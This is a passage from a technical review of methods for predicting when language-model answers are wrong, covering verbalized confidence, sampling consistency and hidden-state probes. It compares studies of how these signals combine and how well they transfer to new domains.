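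Some individual results were much worse than that average. For the model Silma, a detector trained on English answers and tested on Arabic ones had an AUROC of 0.753 when it used attention and token probabilities. The hidden-state summaries alone scored 0.324, which means they usually ranked wrong answers above right ones, and adding them to the other two feature groups lowered the AUROC to 0.433.

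## What verbalized confidence adds to the other signals

None of the predictors in the last three sections used verbalized confidence. BSDetector and Chauhan and colleagues' ensembles included a self-rating but no probe. A stated number takes only a few extra tokens, so even a small gain would justify asking for it.

A low correlation with the other signals does not guarantee that verbalized confidence will improve the prediction, since random numbers also have a low correlation with them. Suppose sampling consistency has an AUROC of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.1 with verbalized confidence, both among correct answers and among wrong ones. Under the normal model described earlier, adding verbalized confidence raises the combined AUROC to 0.83 if its own AUROC is 0.70, but leaves it at 0.80 if its own AUROC is 0.55.

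### Three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared all three kinds of signal but did not combine them. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions: PopQA questions on popular topics, PopQA questions on obscure topics, SimpleQA, GSM8K, easier problems from MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems), and harder problems from MATH. Each of the 30 pairings of model and question set, or "cells", has 500 questions.

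The hidden-state classifier used by Ghosh and colleagues is a semantic entropy probe that reads the last token of the prompt, so the study has no probe trained on correctness. To measure verbalized confidence, they had the model choose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", converted each label to a fixed probability, and then calibrated the probabilities for each cell.

Only 842 test questions, from 10 of the cells, had usable values for all three signals. The models answered 28% of these correctly. The table gives the results.

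| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It can be split into three parts:

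Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low scores, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Here that is 28% of the time, so uncertainty is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.202. A predictor that gave every answer a score of 28% would have this same value as its Brier score. Verbalized confidence improves on that score by 15%, the semantic entropy probe by 25% and sampling consistency by 28%.

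Verbalized confidence has the lowest ECE because its calibrated values stay close to the average accuracy, never exceeding 0.5 in nine of the ten cells. Its resolution is only half that of sampling consistency, and some of that resolution probably comes from pooling cells of different difficulty. With two cells of equal size and accuracies of 10% and 50%, a score that gave every answer its cell's average accuracy would have a resolution of 0.04, higher than the 0.032 in the table. Verbalized confidence's rank correlation with the probe also rose from 0.09 before calibration to 0.83 after it, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between cells.

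The study also counted how often verbalized confidence and sampling consistency disagreed, using a cut-off of 0.5 for each calibrated score. In an earlier run with 831 questions, verbalized confidence was low and sampling consistency high on 90 questions, and the reverse was true on nine. Verbalized confidence could hardly ever count as high, because it never crossed the cut-off in eight of nine cells, so this imbalance is not good evidence of a tendency to hedge. All 90 cases came from two cells, and all nine came from another. Without a cut-off, the average difference between the two scores was close to zero, and the question's length, digits, years or number of named entities did not predict the difference. The study therefore identified no type of question on which a combiner should give more weight to verbalized confidence.

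### The answer depends on the question format

Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of the five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If the three formats measured the same thing, they should rank questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

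The stated confidence scores were also nearly constant. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet chose to pass on 27% of those questions. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% confident should never pass.

Changing the prompt can therefore affect a combined predictor in the same way as changing the domain. There is little reason to expect weights fitted to one prompt format to work with another, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

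### Where the stated value is formed

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence rating. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for the rating. The model could compute its confidence only when it reaches the request, or it could compute it just after the answer and retrieve it later.

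Most of the evidence favours the second. Changing the activations at the line break shifted the rating most at layers 21 to 25, while changing them at the last token before the rating had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. This is consistent with information moving from the line break to the last token. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In a shorter prompt, stopping the final token from attending to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings. Stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control.

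The rating also contained information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. However, these figures describe variance in the rating, not in correctness. If a model states higher confidence on sports questions but answers them no more accurately, the difference adds variance that token probabilities don't explain and that no combiner can use.

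The rating predicted correctness slightly less well than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues did not combine the two. If the two have a correlation of about 0.3, as the reported figures roughly imply, the best combination would have an AUROC of about 0.78 under the normal model. Adding the rating to a good probe would probably help less, because the model computes the rating from activations that a probe can read directly. A probe at the line break could in principle learn whatever the rating contains. In practice, the rating might still help if the probe reads another position or has few labelled answers.

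### Orthogonal directions and correlated scores

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked how a model's internal estimate of its accuracy relates to the confidence it states. They studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, trivia and two other question sets. One linear probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. Another predicted the confidence the model would state when asked to rate itself without solving the problem. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the second up to 85%, but their weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

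It is tempting to conclude that the two signals are independent and would therefore combine well. But the angle between two weight vectors does not determine the correlation between the scores they produce. If h is the hidden state and the scores are w₁ᵀh and w₂ᵀh, their covariance is

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The vectors are orthogonal when w₁ᵀw₂ = 0. This makes the covariance zero if all activations vary equally and independently, but real activations don't. Suppose one score reads only the first activation and the other only the second. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. If the two activations have a correlation of 0.8, so do the scores. Even a correlation of zero would not prove independence, since two scores can have a curved relationship.

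A small cosine is also unsurprising in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. And many different weight vectors can make nearly the same predictions, so the cosine between a single pair is weak evidence.

To address this last problem, Miao and Ungar compared whole groups of directions. Removing ten accuracy directions left 96% to 99% of the explained variance in stated confidence, so the two probes rely on largely separate information. But the strongest correlation they found between scores from the two groups was 0.40, and at most layers it was 0.23 to 0.36. That is fairly low, though not far below the 0.34 to 0.54 that Phillips and colleagues measured between semantic entropy and a probe on TriviaQA. The correlations that matter for a combiner are those among correct answers and among wrong answers, taken separately, and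 Miao and Ungar did not measure them.

The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed directions for high confidence and high accuracy by subtracting average activations. The two directions had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". However, with the joint prompt the model has to give its rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem seems to be enough to cause the change.

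They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number, adjusting the model's activations on each question so that it would state roughly the confidence the probe predicted. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral 7B. This helps a user who sees only the stated number, but it makes that number a copy of the probe's prediction, so a combiner that already has the probe would gain nothing from it. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) uses estimates from hidden states as feedback for training a model, which could also make the model's stated confidence overlap more with those estimates.

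### Hedged wording and semantic entropy

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used the wording of the answer instead of a stated number. They asked models to hedge when unsure and had a larger model score how uncertain each sampled answer sounded. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". They averaged these scores over the samples for each question and used logistic regression to combine the average with semantic entropy. The table gives the AUROCs and the share of questions each model refused to answer. NQ-Open consists of factual questions that people typed into Google.

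| Dataset | Model | Refused | Semantic entropy | Hedging | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 2% | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| NQ-Open | Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral 7B | 6% | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| NQ-Open | Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
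| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 15% | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Combining semantic entropy with hedging beat the better of the two signals in eight of the nine cases, and the average gain over the better signal across all nine was 0.018. The average gain was 0.055 over semantic entropy alone and 0.051 over hedging alone.

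Ji and colleagues counted a refusal as a success, so these figures do not quite measure how well the signals predict correct answers. A model that replies "I don't know" in every sample has a high hedging score and low semantic entropy, but makes no false claim. The hedging score can therefore improve the result just by identifying refusals. For Llama, the gain over semantic entropy was 0.005 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on NQ-Open, where it rarely refused, and 0.045 on PopQA, where it refused 43% of questions.

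Refusals also make transfer harder, because they can reverse what hedging indicates. Hedging mostly indicates a likely error when a model seldom refuses. On TriviaQA, for example, Llama's wrong answers had an average hedging score of 0.50, compared with 0.16 for its correct ones. But when a model often refuses, heavy hedging frequently indicates a refusal, which counts as a success. Ji and colleagues also predicted Llama's hedging from its hidden states at the end of the question. The predicted score had an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA, 0.51 on NQ-Open and 0.36 on PopQA, apparently read in the same direction on all three. If so, a weight learned on TriviaQA would push the combined score the wrong way on PopQA.

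Ji and colleagues fitted and tested their combination on each dataset separately. They did find that adding or removing the direction in activation space that controls hedging on TriviaQA also changed how uncertain the answers sounded on the other two datasets. Miao and Ungar likewise changed stated confidence on three datasets with a direction found on MATH. Both results show that the confidence a model expresses can be controlled across datasets, but not that it is equally informative about correctness on each one.

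### A rank average and the number of samples

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 mini's sampling consistency, P(True) and average of ten stated confidence ratings on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It also tested a combination that averaged the signals' ranks.

| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness | 95% interval | ECE |
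|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Rank average | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.55 | 0.13 |

The combination ranked answers no better than sampling consistency alone, though the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gain or a loss. Verbalized confidence is also hard to compare with the other signals, because the model gave a readable rating for only 39 of the 50 questions.

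Averaging ranks can cause a drop in ECE this large without adding any information. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their average is centred on 0.5, and GPT-4.1 mini answered about half of the GPQA questions correctly elsewhere in the audit. At that accuracy, the average rank of three scores unrelated to correctness or to each other would have an expected ECE of about 0.14. On a task where the model is right 90% of the time, the same procedure would be badly calibrated.

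Only three of 50 AIME competition problems produced readable confidence ratings, and those ratings were nearly constant. A combiner that takes stated confidence as an input needs a rule for missing values, and the share of missing values can change sharply with the task.

The benefit of verbalized confidence may also depend on how many answers the developer samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that combining it with sampling consistency helped most with few samples, and more in mathematics than in other subjects. As the number of samples grew, the two signals ranked questions more similarly and the benefit shrank. Verbalized confidence may therefore be most useful as a low-compute substitute for extra samples.

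Verbalized confidence can predict correctness well on its own and still add almost nothing to another signal. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) added it to a score based on the geometry of a model's reasoning. For Gemini on the medical questions of MedQA, verbalized confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.751, but adding it to the geometry score raised the AUROC by only 0.002. For Claude, adding it raised the AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but by only 0.006 on GPQA, where Claude's ratings of the same question varied about six times as much.

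### Small models that almost always state 95%

Many small models give confidence ratings that barely vary. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models on 524 TriviaQA questions and asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage after answering. On average, the models stated 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions, and even the least extreme model stated 95% or more on 72%.

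A combiner can do little with such a signal. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states 95% confidence on 92 of them and less on the other eight. Even if those eight answers were all wrong, stated confidence would identify only eight of the 40 errors, and its AUROC would be 0.60. The models in the experiment had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. Rescaling can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence.

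Ten verbal categories worked even worse, with six of the seven models mostly failing to answer the questions properly and accuracy falling below 5% for five of them. The particular prompt probably caused this, since it told models not to explain anything. Cacioli tested only one prompt of each kind, always took the most likely next token, and used only trivia questions. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B used both ends of the scale. Cacioli's result is a reason to check how much a model's ratings vary before combining them with other signals, but it doesn't justify ruling them out for every model.

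Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. In a second experiment, Cacioli (2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*) started with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA. Probes on the same model reached up to 0.84. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions, counted how many were correct, and trained the model to state a matching confidence. The planned version failed because it used only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high. An unplanned second version used all the questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.77.

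The retrained model behaves much like a correctness probe whose output is in words. It was trained on labelled trivia answers, and it stated almost only 5% or 95%. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, its AUROC was 0.62, still better than the original model's 0.54, but most of the advantage was gone. The training also lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 57% to 50%.

### All three signals in a new domain

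Searches of research preprints found no study that trains one predictor on a correctness probe, sampling consistency and verbalized confidence and then tests it in another domain. Two experiments from earlier sections come closest. Bakman and colleagues included all three signals among their 19 scores, and Li and colleagues used all three to assess answers about cybersecurity catalogue numbers, but neither group tested whether weights learned on one kind of task still worked on another.

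Much of the material for such a test already exists. Ghosh and colleagues have released their models' sampled answers and ratings for both factual questions and mathematics, and the models' weights are public. A researcher could train a correctness probe on the factual questions, fit one combination of the signals with stated confidence and one without it, and apply both unchanged to GSM8K and MATH. The difference in their performance would be the contribution of verbalized confidence under far shift.

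Two studies of related hidden-state signals suggest that transfer between datasets will be uneven. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that information about a model's later confidence carried over between datasets that need similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes on the activations just after the answer to predict the outcome when the model checks its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that test logical implication, had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, but one trained on TriviaQA had only 0.59 on MNLI.

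The signals can even change in different directions within one conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models trivia and other short-answer questions, then had the user ask again, agree or object. With Qwen2.5 7B, verbalized confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed the same, while the average token probability often rose. A probe trained on first answers and then frozen gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model repeated. After one follow-up, ECE had improved for verbalized confidence, worsened for token probabilities and stayed about the same for P(True). The inputs to a combiner fitted to first answers would therefore change in several ways at once, even if the subject of the questions stayed the same. On new questions, the probe result held only for Qwen2.5 7B and not for four of the other models, so the direction of the change may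 have to be measured for each model.

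## Whether the signals rely on the same cues about the question

If a probe and a consistency score both respond mainly to how hard a question is, a predictor that combines them counts one cue twice. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly. A signal that detects only whether a question is easy has an AUROC of 0.77, and adding a second signal that detects the same thing cannot raise the AUROC. Treating the two as independent evidence would also make the predictor overconfident. Knowing that a question is easy raises the probability of a correct answer from 65% to 90%, but counting that evidence twice raises it to 98%. Fitting the combined predictor to labelled answers would correct this error but could not improve the ranking.

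### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. A signal that depends only on the question gives both answers the same score, so its AUROC drops from 0.77 across questions to 0.5 within a single question. This comparison works only for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin ran both comparisons on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. Kirin sampled four of the model's answers to each of a set of synthetic logic puzzles, which ask whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. A linear probe read the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning.

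The early cut matters because a probe that reads further may detect a conclusion the model has already written. An earlier version of the test read everything up to the final-answer line, and 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. Kirin therefore kept only answers that had not stated one within 48 tokens. Because the cut is fixed, the probe also cannot benefit from differences in length.

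On a first set of 599 puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and token probabilities had 0.515. But prompt length and the number of proof steps gave 0.686 without hidden states. Kirin noticed this only after seeing the main result, so he specified a stricter analysis in advance and ran it on 1,164 new puzzles with longer proofs. Its baseline added six question features: prompt length, proof length, the correct option, and the numbers of variables, facts and rules.

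| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

With question features in the baseline, the gain from hidden states shrinks by about two-thirds. Part of the drop comes from a difference in how Kirin compressed the data. For the first row, he compressed the hidden states and token probabilities together, which left the token probabilities with almost no weight, much as in Ha and Vo's forests. For the second row, he compressed only the hidden states. The remaining gain of 0.053 is uncertain because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong. The baseline is also stricter than any a user could build, since it requires knowing which option is correct.

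The result is clearer when comparing answers to the same question. In 73 test pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline and 69% for the combination. Question features could not help, because they are identical for both answers and cancel out in a linear predictor. The hidden states therefore held information about the answer as well as the question.

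Much of that information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs. The probe seems to have detected answers in which the model was about to reach a conclusion too soon. Across all 237 pairs in the second set, the probe picked the correct answer 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, and 52% of the time otherwise.

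The within-question result may also be specific to this task and model. The probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K and, on a related version of the model, in 57% of 102 logic pairs. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Kirin also tested whether the early probe adds anything to sampling consistency. The baseline included how many of the other samples agreed with an answer, the answer's length and token probabilities, and the question features. Adding the probe changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by less than 0.001 on both the logic puzzles and GSM8K. The probe still carried some information beyond agreement, since it had an AUROC of 0.69 among logic answers that matched every other sample. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so even a good ranking of them could barely affect the overall curve.

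Li and colleagues found a similar overlap when they improved the probe in their cybersecurity experiment. They turned each catalogue number in Qwen's answers into a separate statement and trained the probe on those statements. The probe's own AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its contribution to the combination rose only from 0.002 to 0.004. The other signals already provided most of the information that the better probe detected.

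### Medical questions in new wording, specialties and datasets

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, removed question difficulty as a cue by pairing each of 500 MedQA questions once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Knowing that a question is hard therefore does not help the probe tell which answer is correct. The probe reads the hidden state after a prompt that asks whether the answer is medically correct, so it classifies supplied answers rather than the model's own.

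Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on the textbook versions for four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The probes' average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in the textbook style. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
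|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Dataset, to the medical questions in MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset, to MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The drop for writing style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on how they chose the layer, so it is not clearly smaller than the drop on MMLU. On MedMCQA, the probes scored only 0.52 to 0.60, although the subject was still medicine. Rewriting 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA left the AUROC at 0.56. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong options are written, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it directly. If they are right, a probe can depend on its training dataset even when difficulty gives it no advantage.

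Across the four styles, the probe also beat token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31 and sampling consistency by 0.06 to 0.11. The test used only three samples per question, so it probably understates how well sampling consistency can perform. P(True) was much closer to the probe, coming within 0.01 of it for the two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. It also lost less than the probe when the style changed (0.063 against 0.095).

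Mishra and colleagues did not combine the signals. The probe and P(True) both depend on how the model processes the same prompt, so they may share many errors. Sampling might complement the probe better despite its lower score. A developer would most need to know how P(True) and sampling perform on MedMCQA, where the probe nearly fails.

### Cues that identify the dataset

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that pooling different tasks inflated detectors' scores on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, descriptions of structured data, and answers to questions. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the descriptions contained a statement that the supplied text did not support, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

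A rule that flags every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71 on the pooled data. SAPLMA had 0.70, and ReDeEP, which combines attention with a measure of how much the model uses stored knowledge, had 0.73. Within each task, ReDeEP had 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on descriptions, so most of its pooled score came from differences between tasks. Detectors trained on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55.

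Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to remove such cues from the probe's input. At each layer, they take the hidden state h_Q at the last token of the question and h_A at the last token of the answer. They then subtract the part of h_A that points in the direction of h_Q:

v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q

For example, if h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), the dot product is 6 and ‖h_Q‖² is 4. Subtracting 6/4 = 1.5 times h_Q from h_A leaves v = (0, 1). The method keeps the layers and activations of v that best separate correct from wrong training answers and passes them to a small neural network.

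Yao and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested them on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The table gives the AUROCs. The last column is for a sampling-consistency score, which needs no training and uses ten samples.

| Model | SAPLMA | Question part removed | Question state added as a separate input | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.710 | 0.729 |
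| Llama 2 7B | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.653 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.814 |

The new probe's AUROC is 0.13 to 0.21 higher than that of SAPLMA, the strongest probe in the comparison that uses only the answer. The subtraction accounts for only part of this gain. For the two Qwen models, Yao and colleagues also applied their selection of layers and activations to the original answer state, without the subtraction. This produced at least half of the total gain, raising the AUROC to 0.661 and 0.724.

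Adding the question state back as a separate input improved predictions on familiar data but worsened them on BioASQ. For Qwen3 14B, it raised AUROC from 0.874 to 0.901 on TriviaQA and lowered it from 0.767 to 0.716 on BioASQ.

Even the better version did worse than sampling consistency for all four models, by 0.007 to 0.039. It takes far less compute, since it needs no extra answers. But Yao and colleagues did not test whether combining it with sampling consistency, the stronger signal in the new domain, improves on sampling consistency alone.

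The subtraction also leaves some information about the question in place. A measure of how strongly the features reflect the source dataset fell by only about 45% for both Qwen models. Information about the question is not always harmful, since in the same comparison a probe that used only the question scored 0.711 and 0.730 on BioASQ, higher than the probe on the unmodified answer state.

### Probes that read only the question

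In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on a wider range of questions. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model wrote anything. The probe is the difference between the average state for questions the model later answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. A new question scores high if its state lies far in that direction.

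The probe was trained on TriviaQA for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested on five other datasets: people's birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic medals, simple sums and GSM8K. One comparison method was a classifier trained on embeddings of the questions from a separate model. It learns which questions tend to be hard, but has no access to the hidden states of the model that answers them. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

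| Test questions | Question-only probe | Classifier on question text | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (in-distribution) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier beats the probe on familiar questions for five of the six models, but the probe does better on new factual questions. This suggests that the hidden state reflects whether this particular model knows the answer, while the text classifier depends more on the topics and wording of TriviaQA. A cue about the question can transfer between factual datasets if it concerns the model's knowledge.

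The probe even works on simple sums, but it is close to chance on GSM8K, whose problems need several steps of reasoning. More training data did not improve its performance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction for factual knowledge differs from the one for mathematical reasoning. Success on GSM8K may also be harder to predict before the model begins to reason, because a mistake can occur at any step.

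How much a question-only probe improves on predictions from the question's text also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with the best of four classifiers that use features such as the question's words, length and topic. On samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the probe for Qwen3 1.7B was more accurate than the best text classifier by 4 percentage points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margins were 25 and 21 points.

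Model size does not explain the difference, since Qwen3 4B had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA. Refusals explain little of it. Llama refused to answer 63% of the PopQA questions, and Kazei counted refusals as incorrect, so the probe could have gained an advantage by predicting refusals. With refusals excluded, Llama's margins were still 21 and 18 points. Kazei suggests that the difference may arise because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

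How well the probes transferred to new data also differed between models. Kazei moved each probe between PopQA, TriviaQA and a third set of factual questions without retraining it. Llama's probe kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. The probes for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B did worse on average than that guess, although Gemma's had done better than Qwen's on data like that used to train them.

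Kazei's text classifiers are fairly simple, and he notes that a stronger one might predict more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' text classifier outperformed most of their probes on TriviaQA, so some of Llama's margin might disappear if it were compared with a stronger classifier. Their results also show that a text baseline's advantage can vanish on new data, so the baseline needs testing there too.

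### Errors that every sample repeats

Comparing a model's answers to the same question cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues call this a self-consistent error and define it as a wrong main answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples.

Self-consistent errors may matter more as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Sampling consistency would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

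To compare the two kinds of error, Tan and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of each, alongside correct answers. They used two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A transferred probe is trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other. The table gives the average AUROC over models and datasets.

| Predictor | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
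|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, in-distribution | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe, transferred | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Probes on two models, in-distribution | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Probes on two models, transferred | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Semantic entropy scores low almost by definition, because all these errors have zero entropy. If 90% of the correct answers also have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, with ties counted as half. The probes do much better, but Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of error. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might detect fewer of these errors.

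The last two rows add hidden states from a second language model. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe scores its hidden states. The combined score is

s = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the error scores from the probes on the first and second models, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 tuned on validation data. The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to repeat the same one.

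On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raises the average AUROC by 0.06 in-distribution and by 0.08 after transfer. Most combinations in earlier sections gained less, or nothing, when the dataset changed. But the second model's gains are measured against the first model's probe, not the better of the two. Tan and colleagues report scores for both components only for Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, in-distribution.

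| Second model | First model's probe | Second model's probe | Combination | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.825 | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.825 | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

When the second model is much larger, nearly all of the gain comes from its probe, and for Qwen2.5 72B the tuned weighting gives the first model no weight. The small Llama model is a better example of complementary signals. Its probe is slightly weaker than the first model's, yet the combination beats both probes by at least 0.02. The small Qwen model, which is from the same family as the first, adds only about half as much. There are no separate scores for the second model's probe on the other dataset, so it is unclear whether the combination still beats its best component after transfer.
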